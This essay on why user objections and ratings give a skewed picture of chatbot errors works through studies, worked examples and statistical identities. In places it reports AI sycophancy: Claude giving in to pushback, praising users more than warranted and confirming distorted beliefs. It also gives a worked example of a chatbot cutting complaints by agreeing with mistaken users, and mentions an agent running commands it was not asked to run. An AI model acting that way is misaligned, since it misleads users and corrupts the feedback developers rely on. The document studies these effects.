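
Showing Luna examples of real users' replies made its overall rate of pushback more realistic but didn't make it respond to contradiction. Huang also told it to rely only on knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed with them. It then disputed 41.3% of incorrect endorsements, down from 56.6%, but still disputed 52.0% of incorrect challenges, down only slightly from 53.7%.

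A developer who used Luna to estimate how well objections identify errors would get a very favorable estimate. Huang's data may exaggerate the problem a little, because the model that judged correctness belongs to the same family as Luna and probably judges some claims the same way. But with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, Luna still pushed back about twice as often against incorrect challenges as against correct ones (49.5% and 25.4%). Under that judge, real users showed a similar ratio but pushed back much less often.

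### Advice about people's own lives

People also push back more on some subjects than others. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and a classifier identified roughly 38,000 of those in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in the other subjects, which included health, careers and money.

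Users who object to an answer about their partner may be correcting a mistake, since they know the partner well and Claude has heard only one side of the story. They may also object because they care about the relationship and dislike what they hear. One user asked whether their text messages sounded anxious and clingy, and pushed back on the reply. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reversed itself. A newer one, Claude Opus 4.7, explained that the messages were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The study does not separate objections that supplied a missing fact from those that expressed disappointment.

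Among the same conversations, Claude was *sycophantic*, agreeing with or praising the user more than was warranted, in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks pressure from the user is part of the cause, since Claude's training encourages it to be helpful and empathetic and it hears only the user's account of events.

Some of the difference follows from the definition of sycophancy, which included Claude failing to maintain its position when challenged. That can only happen if someone challenges it. The mix of subjects explains much less. Relationship conversations had high rates of both pushback and sycophancy (25%), but they made up only 12% of the sample. If pushback and sycophancy were unrelated within each subject, this overlap would produce a gap of about one percentage point, whereas the actual gap was nine.

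A chatbot's concession is therefore weak evidence that the user was right. Developers who treat an apology or a changed answer as confirmation of an objection would count some mistaken objections as errors by the chatbot. If objecting usually gets users the answer they wanted, they also have reason to object again, whether or not they were right the first time, though nobody has shown that they do.

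### Users who try to fix an answer and users who give up

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture of what people do when a conversation goes badly. It covers 249,834 conversations on the Claude website from two weeks in April and May 2026. Claude answered a set of questions about each conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals.

Claude found *friction* in 49.7% of conversations. Friction is much broader than error and covers anything that slows a user down, including vague requests and links that Claude cannot open. The researchers traced 38.6% of it to the model alone and 19.4% to the user alone. Most of the rest began with an unclear request that Claude then misinterpreted.

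Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. They repaired the problem directly in 49.7% of these conversations, by correcting a misunderstanding or supplying something missing. They repeated or rephrased the request in 22.3%, and started again within the same chat in 0.8%. The other users were passive. Some changed the subject without mentioning the problem, and others left Claude to work out what had gone wrong.

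These figures suggest that most people speak up, but they probably overstate how many do. Pasting in the text of a web page that Claude could not open counts as a repair, although the user has not disputed anything. More seriously, Claude had to detect friction from the conversation itself, so the figures exclude users who gave up without saying so. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe people who left the chat to start over.

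The classifications may also be less accurate than the size of the sample suggests. The researchers tested each question on only ten WildChat conversations, revising it until Claude's answers on those same ten matched their own. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and that such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

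Asking users directly can reveal dissatisfaction they didn't express to the AI. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, had 107 people submit ChatGPT conversations, mark the answers that dissatisfied them and say what they did next. The participants marked 511 answers. They did nothing about the problem in 34% of cases, including those where they ended the conversation. They said more clearly what they wanted in 38%, and they pointed out an error, corrected it or questioned whether the answer was right in only 15%.

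The share of cases in which people did nothing rises to 47% when averaged by person instead of by answer. People who submitted many bad answers evidently tried harder to fix them than people who submitted one or two. Both figures are well above the 21% of users who were passive in the Claude study. The comparison is loose, because ChatGPT was a weaker product at the time and the two teams counted different things. But we would expect this difference if many of the people who give up are not visible in transcripts.

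Users usually pointed out the error when ChatGPT gave inaccurate information, but often just ended the conversation when it refused to answer. The sample included only 27 refusals, but refusals seem to drive some users away as well as provoking the pushback that the Oxford group observed.

People readily speak up when invited to. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants named 72% of the errors they said they had noticed, partly because their task included requesting changes. Ordinary users have no such task and can leave whenever they like, so 72% is probably close to the highest rate a developer could hope for.

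### Users who defer to the AI

Some users accept an answer because they have handed the decision over to the AI. *Who's in Charge?* looks at three forms of this in conversations with Claude: Claude confirms doubtful or delusional beliefs, users ask it to settle moral questions for them, or users let it script their personal decisions, for example by writing every message they send to a romantic interest. A classifier rated each conversation's potential for such effects. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, confirmation of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

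The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So by this measure, the people who deferred most were more content than other users.

The ratings differed once there were signs that a user had been affected. People who took on a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they had not realised the belief was false. People who had acted against their own judgment rated theirs well below average. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then told it "I should have listened to my own intuition." But the classifier used such expressions of regret to help identify these cases, so low ratings were to be expected. Users who regretted a message and never came back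 to the conversation are missing from the group.

This evidence is limited because each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated an assistant that told them to decide for themselves. Still, the ratings don't suggest that heavy deference to the assistant bothers users at the time. A developer who relied on complaints to detect it would mostly find the few users who later regretted deferring.

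Relationships attracted the most pushback of any subject in the personal guidance study, and conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential in this one, at about 8%. The same subject can therefore produce an unusual number of objections and an unusual amount of uncritical acceptance. A developer who saw only the objections might conclude that people are especially suspicious of relationship advice.

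### Whether confidence and motivation explain it

There is little direct evidence that confident people object more, although it seems obvious. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the confident participants who resisted wrong answers only had to choose an option on a form, which is easier than telling the chatbot it is wrong.

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing this, though they looked at knowledge rather than confidence. They compared people who rated their own knowledge of language models as high or low. The high-knowledge group identified or corrected an error in response to 18.7% of bad answers, and the low-knowledge group in response to 6.1%. When averaged by person, though, the rates were 12% and 8%, a small difference compared with the variation within each group. The share of bad answers to which people did nothing was lower for the high-knowledge group when counted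 by answer (31% against 39%) but slightly higher when averaged by person (47% against 44%). A few knowledgeable people who submitted many bad answers and disputed a lot of them could account for most of the apparent effect.

Whether users feel entitled to object is even harder to measure. Shao and colleagues classified users' tone as blunt in 81.5% of conversations and as deferential in only 0.4%, so fear of offending Claude probably keeps few people quiet. But a blunt user can still assume that Claude knows better.

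Users criticised answers most often on tasks with moderate stakes, where criticism was the main way they engaged with the answer in 18% of conversations. Criticism was less common on high-stakes tasks, such as contracts and regulatory filings, although users put more work into them. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks without lasting consequences. Users mainly asked for explanations in 21% of high-stakes conversations, up from 11% in the tier below. This suggests that caring about the outcome isn't enough to make people criticise an answer. Someone with a contract to sign may care very much about a mistake in it but not know enough to find one, so they ask what a clause means. Because each conversation received only one label, some that Claude classified mainly as requests for explanation may also contain objections.

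The evidence that people object when they expect it to help is suggestive at best. Objecting now often seems to help. In the Claude conversations, friction led to progress in 81.5% of cases where users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of cases where they corrected a factual error. The early ChatGPT users had less reason to object, since they rated the effectiveness of identifying or correcting errors at an average of 4.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.0 for explaining more precisely what they wanted.

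None of this shows that people object because they expect to succeed. They may challenge Claude's reasoning mainly when they already have a good argument, which would make success more likely anyway. The measured success rate may also be too high, because a model judged success from the transcript. If Claude gave in to a mistaken objection, the conversation could easily look as if Claude and the user had resolved a problem.

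The best evidence about motives comes from changing how hard it is to object. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built a chatbot interface with six aids, each aimed at one barrier. Twenty people completed one task with this interface and another with ordinary ChatGPT, and gave more frequent and more useful feedback with the aids.

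Because the same people used both interfaces, differences in personality or expertise can't explain the result. But the experiment was small, and it doesn't isolate motivation. An aid that makes answers easier to verify may help people notice errors as well as report them, and feedback includes requests for changes that don't dispute the answer. Still, if an interface can change how much the same people say, redesigning an app may raise or lower the number of objections even if the quality of the answers doesn't change.

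## Heavy users, regions and communities in the pool

The pool of objections also depends on whose conversations a system has in the first place. A group of users can dominate the pool by holding more conversations than other people, or by objecting more often per conversation. If a group holds a share *s* of all conversations and objects in a fraction *r* of them, then:

share of the pool = (*s* × *r*) ÷ (the sum of *s* × *r* over all groups)

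Suppose a service has 100 users and 1,000 conversations, and five of the users hold 500 of those conversations. If everyone objects in 4% of conversations, the five supply 20 of the 40 objections, or half. If the five object in 8% while everyone else stays at 4%, they supply 40 of 60, or two thirds. Each of the five then supplies, on average, 38 times as many objections as each of the other 95 users, because they have 19 times as many conversations and object twice as often.

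Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate what share of answers are wrong, the developer should let the five users count for half, because they received half the answers. Their higher objection rate would still be misleading, unless they really do get more wrong answers. If the developer wants to know how many people the errors reach, the number of conversations these users have would be misleading too.

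### The developers in SWE-chat

A few hundred people can produce a large number of objections. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, with more than 229,000 prompts, from developers who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire and chose to publish their sessions alongside their code. The September 2026 version has 589 users, who average about 30 sessions each. About 16% of the sessions come from one project, Entire's own code.

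Claude Code sessions made up about 69% of the collection. In those sessions, users pushed back by message on 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent on 4.5%. The pushback rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all of the final code or none of it. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a documentation file, but it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

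The 45.7% includes more than complaints about mistakes. The classifier was told to count any change of requirements midway through a task as a correction, including "on second thought, skip the tests". A developer who writes that may have no complaint about what the agent did. The researchers chose a small model as the classifier because it was much cheaper than the most accurate one. It matched the human labels on whether a message was pushback for 79 of 100 messages, while two human readers agreed with each other on 85 of 90.

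The concentration of users is visible in the results by topic. The researchers grouped about half of the English prompts into 20 topics. User interface work and debugging version-control records drew the most pushback, at 74% each. But 61% of the prompts on version-control records came from Entire, which was working on its own product for storing session logs in version control. Most of the evidence for that topic's high ranking therefore comes from one company.

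Baumann and colleagues also had a language model classify the user in each session by type. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects how the agent carries it out. Its frequency is weak evidence that unusually demanding people dominate the data, because the researchers instructed the model to prefer this label to "other" for anyone with specific technical demands, even if that person seldom corrected the agent.

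Nitpicking isn't entirely a fixed trait either. When the researchers assigned each user the type that described most of their sessions, that type matched 74.5% of their sessions on average. The 22% of users with only one session match automatically, so the figure for the rest is probably lower.

The dataset also misses developers who throw away all of the agent's work, because a session log becomes public only when the developer commits code. The share of sessions abandoned this way is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that counting each one as a zero would lower the average success rating from 73.2 to 65.9 if they made up 10% of the total, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

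The pushback rate has the same gap, and it is unknown whether the measured rate is too high or too low. Some developers may complain repeatedly before abandoning a session, while others leave as soon as they see the result.

Results can also shift as more people join. Between April and September 2026, SWE-chat grew from 205 to 707 projects, and the share of the agents' code that ended up in commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents could explain the rise, but so could a different mix of developers.

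### Whether heavy users object more often

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than newcomers, on about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared the following February. Its experienced users had therefore gained their experience within about five months, so they were heavy users as well as practised ones.

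The increase is close to the doubling in the example above. It doesn't show that heavy users are more critical, because newcomers more often approve each step in advance, so they can refuse a step without interrupting.

Experienced users may also have more to object to because the agent does more work for them per turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, and had a model rate how expert each user seemed at the task. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions by the agent, and an expert's about 12. If newcomers resemble novices and experienced users resemble experts, the interruption rates come to about 1 per 100 actions for newcomers and 0.75 for experienced users. This comparison is rough, because someone can use Claude Code every day and still be a novice at a particular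 task. Still, the apparent difference between the groups could disappear, or even reverse, when interruptions are counted per action.

SWE-chat's users interrupted Claude Code on 4.5% of turns, slightly less often than the new users in Anthropic's study, although people who install a tool to log their coding sessions are presumably not beginners. This doesn't settle the question, because the two studies may count turns differently and SWE-chat is missing sessions that users interrupted and then abandoned.

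Interruptions also depend on whether the agent gives people a convenient moment to object. In SWE-chat, the step where an agent finishes its plan and asks to start work made up only 0.1% of agent actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Users who work with plans will therefore tend to interrupt at this point, which users who never ask for a plan don't reach.

Heavy chatbot use may go with more objections in coding and fewer in areas where users rarely find out that they were misled, though no study has compared the two directly. Yazan and colleagues found that frequent users trust chatbots more, which we would expect to make them object less. Their participants were answering factual questions, where mistakes are harder to discover than in coding. A programmer can trust an agent enough to let it work unsupervised and still stop it when a test fails.

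The effect of volume is much clearer. If sessions are equally long and both users interrupt at the newcomers' rate of 5%, a user with 750 sessions supplies 75 times as many interruptions as a user with ten. If the heavier user interrupts at 9% instead, that rises to 135 times as many. The uncertain difference in rates therefore adds much less than the difference in use.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start, and have tried twice as many kinds of task. Use of some features is even more concentrated in a small group. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, cites a chart in which power users use the most powerful features seven times as much as the median paying user. Feedback about those features would come mostly from people who use them in demanding ways.

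Inexperienced people are also more likely to leave when something goes wrong. In the study of expertise, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic counted a session as abandoned if it failed and the agent wrote no code. The comparison adjusts for the type of work, its estimated value and whether the user seemed to work in software.

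This suggests that novices often leave when they run into problems, while people who know the subject stay and steer the agent. But the evidence is partly circular, because one of the signals the model used to rate expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Users could therefore raise their rating by objecting, and those who left early had little chance to show what they knew.

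Long-standing users also bring different questions. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely than newer users to be using Claude for work. A pool dominated by long-standing users would contain relatively few complaints about recipes or sports scores, even if Claude got those wrong just as often.

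Long-time Claude users' conversations were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed after adjusting for the task, model and country. These users may have learned to use Claude better. But Anthropic points out that the data excludes people who signed up a year ago and have since left, so some of the difference may be because disappointed users quit. Long-time users as a group can therefore look easier to please even if no one has become more satisfied.

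### Countries and languages

According to Anthropic's March report, the 20 countries with the heaviest use of Claude per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted usage in February 2026, up from 45% in the previous report. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) found that national income per person explained much of the difference between countries. Within the US, usage became less concentrated, with the top five states' share of per-person use falling from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026.

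OpenAI describes the global gap as closing. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person and reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most between the first and second quarters of 2026. But a country can climb several places in a ranking while its distance from the leaders grows, so the two companies may both be right about their own products.

The number of objections a country contributes depends on its total use, which can be high even when use per person is low. Anthropic reports that India accounted for 5.8% of Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States. India has about a sixth of the world's people, so its use per person is below the world average. If Indian users object as often as everyone else, they supply 5.8% of the objections, and if they object half as often, they supply 3.0%. Even that difference would reduce India's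 share of the pool less than low use per person already has.

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of 10,000 questions about American taxes wrong and 25% of 200 questions about Peruvian taxes. If users object to a tenth of the errors in each group and never dispute a correct answer, the pool contains 50 complaints about American taxes and five about Peruvian ones. A developer who wants to prevent as many errors as possible should start with the American questions. But someone asking about Peruvian taxes is five times as likely to get a wrong answer. Dividing the complaints on each subject by the number of questions about it reveals this difference, as long as the log records the subject. The comparison would still be skewed if Peruvians and Americans objected to errors at different rates.

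Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* provides the most direct evidence on whether those rates differ. It measured behaviors including questioning Claude's reasoning and checking its facts, and found consistent results across the six languages in its sample. This counts against the idea that speakers of some languages hardly ever challenge an answer.

The comparison covered only English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and German. Over half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, and the comparison left out two of the three leading ones, Portuguese and Arabic. A language is also a poor stand-in for a culture. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima may have different habits, and Claude's users in either city may not be typical of its residents.

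Cultural norms against open disagreement with a shopkeeper or a colleague could also keep people from disagreeing with a chatbot. They might complain to a friend or try another product instead, and neither would appear in the log. But such norms may carry over only weakly to software, since Shao and colleagues found hardly any Claude conversations in which the user was deferential. Their figure is an average over all users, however, so rates could still differ between countries.

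The way researchers detect objections can also create apparent differences between groups of users. Erdal's search for pushback, for example, used English words and kept only English conversations. If a classifier found 60% of objections in English but only 30% in Arabic, Arabic speakers would appear half as critical even if they objected just as often. A developer might then wrongly attribute the gap to the users instead of the classifier.

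The claim that some countries dominate the pool is therefore based only on usage data. It assumes that people in different countries object at roughly similar rates. The comparison of six languages makes this plausible but does not prove it. The evidence does not support the claim that one nationality complains more than another.

### People whose conversations never reach the log

Some communities are missing because their members have not agreed to share their conversations or cannot share them. Developers who work on private company code are absent from SWE-chat, which covers only public projects. Baumann and colleagues note that agents might do worse on private code, because it is old and poorly documented, or better, because it uses well-organised internal libraries. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), public chat collections lean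 towards casual use, while a handful of AI companies hold the data on real-world use.

The companies' own figures also have gaps, often because they exclude certain types of account. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, which individuals generally manage themselves. It excludes business accounts, education accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that the data therefore understates use at work and in education.

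OpenAI published these figures to describe usage, but a pool of objections from the same accounts would have the same gap. It would omit a lawyer's correction of a false citation made through a firm's account, but include the same lawyer's argument about a recipe on a personal account. If people ask different kinds of questions on the two accounts, the pool will overstate the share of the chatbot's mistakes that concern home life.

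Other people use an AI model through another company's product. A shopper may argue with a store's assistant without knowing whose model it runs on. In its study of agents, Anthropic explains that it can't reliably group the requests it receives from such products into sessions, so it analysed single actions and could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to. This kind of analysis can't show whether the shopper disputed the answer two messages later, even if the store has that information.

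In some work, no user is present to object. The study of expertise in Claude Code excludes non-interactive use, in which the agent runs without anyone exchanging messages with it. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. Errors in this work can surface only when someone later inspects the result, and that person may complain to a colleague instead of the agent.

AI products also differ in who chooses to use them. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed Americans in March and April 2026 about the AI services they use each week. According to TokenFeed's *The wealthy are letting AI negotiate for them*, 80% of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning more than $100,000 a year, compared with 56% of ChatGPT's. Because Claude has a smaller share of lower-income users, a mistake about food assistance or unemployment benefits could draw far fewer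 objections there than on ChatGPT, even if both systems made it equally often.

The two products may also differ in their balance of men and women. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage, and only 12% of them were women. OpenAI estimates from first names that women make up over half of the ChatGPT users whose gender it can infer. The figures are not strictly comparable because Claude users chose whether to answer the survey, but the gap is large enough to suggest that men supply a larger share of the objections on Claude than on ChatGPT.

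Women in the survey also worked with Claude more iteratively, even after Anthropic accounted for differences in occupation. Users have more chances to object in back-and-forth conversations, so women may account for a larger share of objections to Claude's answers than of its users, though the survey didn't measure this.

Surveying users directly could reach people who never object in a chat, but for this survey Anthropic dropped everyone with fewer than five sessions during a period of a few weeks, because so few sessions give an unreliable picture of how a person uses Claude. The results would therefore leave out anyone who tried Claude twice, got two bad answers and left.

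## How selection distorts the pooled signal

A developer who reads an objection wants to know how likely it is that the disputed answer is wrong. The objection alone can't settle this, because users also dispute correct answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the error rate *e*, the hit rate *a* and the false objection rate *b*:

P(wrong, given an objection) = *ea* ÷ (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

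Here *ea* is the share of all answers that are wrong and draw an objection, and (1 − *e*)*b* is the share that are correct and draw one.

### What one objection is worth

Huang's WildChat data give *a* and *b* for one situation, in which the chatbot challenges a view the user has stated. Users pushed back after 23.8% of the challenges that a model judged incorrect and 19.3% of those it judged correct. Suppose 5% of such challenges are incorrect. Out of 10,000 challenges, users would push back on 119 of the 500 incorrect ones and about 1,834 of the 9,500 correct ones. Pushback therefore raises the probability that a challenge is incorrect only from 5% to 6.1%.

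With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge of correctness, the two rates were 26.6% and 13.8%, and an objection raises the probability of an error to 9.2%. For endorsements of the user's view, the rates were 12.2% and 7.2%, and an objection raises the probability to 8.2%. If the true rates for challenges were at the unfavorable ends of their margins of error, users would object to incorrect challenges less often than to correct ones, and an objection would lower the probability of an error to 4.0%. At the favorable ends, an objection would raise it to 8.8%.

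The 5% is an assumption, and errors were more common in Huang's sample. The overall rate of pushback implies that the first judge considered about a quarter of the challenges incorrect. An objection then raises the probability from 25% to 29%, which is still a small change.

Objections are weak evidence here because most answers are correct and users dispute many of the correct ones. When 19 answers are correct for every wrong one, a disputed answer is more likely wrong than right only if the rate at which users dispute wrong answers (*a*) is more than 19 times the rate at which they dispute correct ones (*b*). Users who dispute 20% of wrong answers would have to leave about 99% of correct ones undisputed. Programmers who complain only when their code crashes might be that selective, but people defending an opinion evidently aren't.

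These calculations use only the fact that someone objected. A developer who reads the objection can often judge more accurately whether the answer was wrong, because a pasted error message is stronger evidence than "are you sure?" But reading takes time, so a company with millions of objections will mostly just count them.

### When silence is evidence

The same rule gives the probability that an answer is wrong when nobody objects:

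P(wrong, given silence) = *e*(1 − *a*) ÷ (*e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*))

Silence here means a reply that contains no objection, since Huang's rates leave out users who never replied. Silence lowers the probability of an error from 5% to 4.7% with Huang's first pair of rates for challenges, and to 4.3% with the second pair.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied when people may draw conclusions from silence, including in the essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). His later newspaper column *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. Such reasoning works for some subjects. If nobody has reported that the Eiffel Tower collapsed, it is probably still standing. The same reasoning works badly for conditions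 in a local prison, which newspapers may not cover at all.

According to Goldberg, the absence of news is strong evidence only if the facts are easy to observe, reporters are competent and succeed in publishing what they find, and their reports reach us. These conditions closely match the steps behind the hit rate.

The value of silence as evidence that an answer is correct depends on *a*, the share of wrong answers that users dispute. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and users dispute 1% of the correct ones. If they also dispute 90% of the wrong ones, an undisputed answer has only a 0.5% chance of being wrong. If they dispute only 12% of the wrong ones, that chance is 4.5%. The developer learns almost nothing from silence in the second case, although users dispute few answers in both cases.

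Goldberg also defends a more generous rule for conversation, that people are entitled by default to take a listener's silence as acceptance of an assertion. Klieber (2024) explains in *Conversational silence reconsidered* that Goldberg thinks people who stay silent should expect others to draw this conclusion. *Silence and Objecting* (2018) criticises the rule as disconnected from the actual world. Whatever its merits between people, the rule transfers poorly to chatbots. A user who closes the chat window doesn't worry about seeming to agree, as someone who lets a friend's false claim pass might, and probably doesn't imagine that a developer will draw any conclusion from it.

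Even weak evidence can add up if many users receive the same answer, because each objection raises the odds of an error a little and each silence lowers them a little. At Huang's first pair of rates, about 480 users would have to react independently to the same incorrect challenge to raise the probability of an error from 5% to 50%. At the second pair, it would take about 50. A popular product can easily reach those numbers on common questions. But the developer has to know *a* and *b* for the question, and these differ between subjects.

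### Rankings that reverse

Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 coding questions and 10,000 questions about medication, and gets 4% of the coding answers and 12% of the medication answers wrong. Programmers can run the code and see when it fails, so they object to 50% of the wrong answers. They also object to 5% of the correct ones. People who ask about medication have no easy way to test the answers, and they object to 6% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. These numbers are made up, but the gap between the subjects is plausible.

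| | Coding | Medication |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 1,200 |
| Objections to wrong answers | 200 | 72 |
| Objections to correct answers | 480 | 88 |
| All objections | 680 | 160 |
| Share of objections that are right | 29% | 45% |
| Share of undisputed answers that are wrong | 2.1% | 11.5% |

Answers about medication contain three times as many errors as answers about coding but draw less than a quarter as many objections. Dividing objections by the number of questions doesn't correct this mismatch, because the two subjects have equally many questions.

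Checking the objections doesn't correct the ranking either. If an expert threw out every mistaken objection, 200 coding objections and 72 medication objections would remain. This removes the effect of *b* but not of *a*. Ranking two subjects by confirmed objections gives the wrong order whenever their hit rates differ by a larger factor than their error rates, and in the opposite direction. Here the assistant makes three times as many errors about medication, but users are more than eight times as likely to report an error in code.

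The expert would also find that objections about medication are more often right. A developer looking at totals could easily miss this, and might dismiss the subject because few people complain about it.

The distortion gets worse if a company judges its engineers by the number of objections. Halving the coding errors would prevent 200 mistakes and reduce objections from 680 to 590. Halving the medication errors would prevent 600 mistakes but reduce objections only from 160 to 130. Engineers who wanted the biggest drop in objections would work on the coding errors, even if both repairs cost the same.

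### Objections that point the wrong way

Objections can also mislead a developer about the direction of a system's errors. Suppose a medical assistant sends 100 people to hospital unnecessarily and wrongly reassures 300 others. In the first group, 40% object, but only 5% of the second group do, because they discover the mistake much later. The pool then contains 40 complaints that the assistant is too cautious and 15 that it is not cautious enough. A developer who followed the majority would make the assistant less cautious. It would then wrongly reassure even more people, an error that is already three times as common as sending people to hospital unnecessarily.

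Pushback can also make a balanced answer to a contested question look biased if one side objects more often. Suppose 5,000 supporters and 5,000 opponents of rent control ask whether it works, and all receive the same balanced answer. If 10% of supporters and 2% of opponents object, the developer receives 500 complaints from supporters and 100 from opponents. The developer may conclude that the answer is biased against rent control and revise it until both sides complain equally, by which point it will lean towards the supporters.

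A chatbot can also avoid complaints by telling users what they already think. Suppose 1,000 people hold a mistaken belief, and a chatbot corrects 500 of them and agrees with the other 500. At Huang's rates, the corrections draw about 97 objections and the wrong endorsements draw 61, so most of the objections are to correct replies. If the chatbot agreed with all 1,000 instead, objections would fall from about 158 to 122, but its errors would double.

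That calculation assumes the difference between challenges and endorsements would persist if the chatbot changed its behavior, which Huang's data can't show. But if even part of the difference is real, fewer objections can mean a worse chatbot.

### Trends that come from the users

A fall in objections over time looks the same on a chart whether it happened because the answers improved, users became less watchful, or critical users left.

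Suppose 5% of answers are wrong throughout the year. In January, users dispute 20% of the wrong answers and 3% of the correct ones, which comes to 385 objections per 10,000 answers. By December, they trust the system more and dispute 12% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones. Objections fall by 35%, to 250 per 10,000 answers, even though the error rate hasn't changed.

Departures have the same effect. Suppose 1,000 users each have one conversation per week. 100 of them are critics who object in 30% of their conversations, and the rest object in 2%, so the overall rate is 4.8%. If half the critics leave for a rival product, the rate falls to 3.5%, which looks like an improvement even though the company has lost 50 dissatisfied customers and the remaining users behave as before.

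A rise can also mislead. *Who's in Charge?* tracked conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions rose, especially after May 2025. The timing matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the paper leaves the cause open. Different people may have started submitting ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more, and ratings alone can't separate these explanations from an effect of the new models.

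### Why more ratings do not help

Collecting more ratings usually doesn't make up for flaws in the ratings, though companies often hope it will. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula that shows why a large number of ratings usually isn't enough.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of conversations left the user satisfied, and has thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for a few of them. Let *R* be 1 for a conversation with a rating and 0 for one without. Let *Y* be 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. The response share *f* is the average of *R* over all conversations. The share of satisfied users among those who gave ratings is the average of *R* × *Y* divided by *f*. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of *Y* over all conversations, gives the error:

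error = (average of *RY* − *f* × average of *Y*) ÷ *f*

The part in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *Y*, a measure of how far the two go together. A covariance always equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, which measure how much each quantity varies. Because *R* is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substituting this and dividing by *f* gives Meng's identity:

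error = correlation between *R* and *Y* × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × standard deviation of *Y*

The first factor is what Meng calls the *data defect correlation*. It is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to give ratings, and positive if satisfied users are more likely to. The second factor grows as the response share shrinks. The third reflects how much users differ. If all users felt the same, a single rating would be enough to estimate satisfaction perfectly. The identity is purely algebraic, so it holds for any set of ratings, as long as each rating reports *Y* correctly.

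For example, suppose half of all conversations satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 1.5% of their conversations and dissatisfied users rate 0.5%, so *f* is 1%. Three quarters of the ratings are then thumbs-up, which happens to be the share that Claude's users gave in late 2024. The developer overestimates satisfaction by 25 percentage points. The correlation behind this error is only 0.05, but the second factor multiplies it by almost ten:

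0.05 × √(0.99 ÷ 0.01) × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

A useful way to express the damage is to ask how many randomly chosen users would give an equally good estimate. The typical error of a random sample of *m* ratings is the standard deviation divided by √*m*. Setting this equal to the error in Meng's identity gives

*m* ≈ *f* ÷ ((1 − *f*) × correlation²) = 0.01 ÷ (0.99 × 0.0025) ≈ 4

The ratings are worth about four random ones. The total number of ratings doesn't appear in the formula, so this holds for ten thousand ratings or ten million, as long as they cover 1% of conversations. Nam and colleagues found that developers at Google rated 0.6% of turns with a thumbs up or down. At that response share, with the same correlation, the ratings would be worth between two and three random ones, however many there were.

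A correlation of 0.05 is larger than it looks. Meng shows that when only 1% of people respond and the population is evenly split, the correlation can't exceed about 0.1, a limit it reaches only if everyone who responds is on the same side. A correlation of 0.05 is therefore half the maximum, and in the example it means that satisfied users are three times as likely to click.

Much smaller differences still do harm. If satisfied users rated 1.05% of their conversations and dissatisfied users 0.95%, the correlation would be 0.005. Meng estimated a correlation of about -0.005 for Trump supporters in a large survey before the 2016 US election, meaning that they were slightly less likely than others to report their preference. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400, which would still be enough for many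 purposes.

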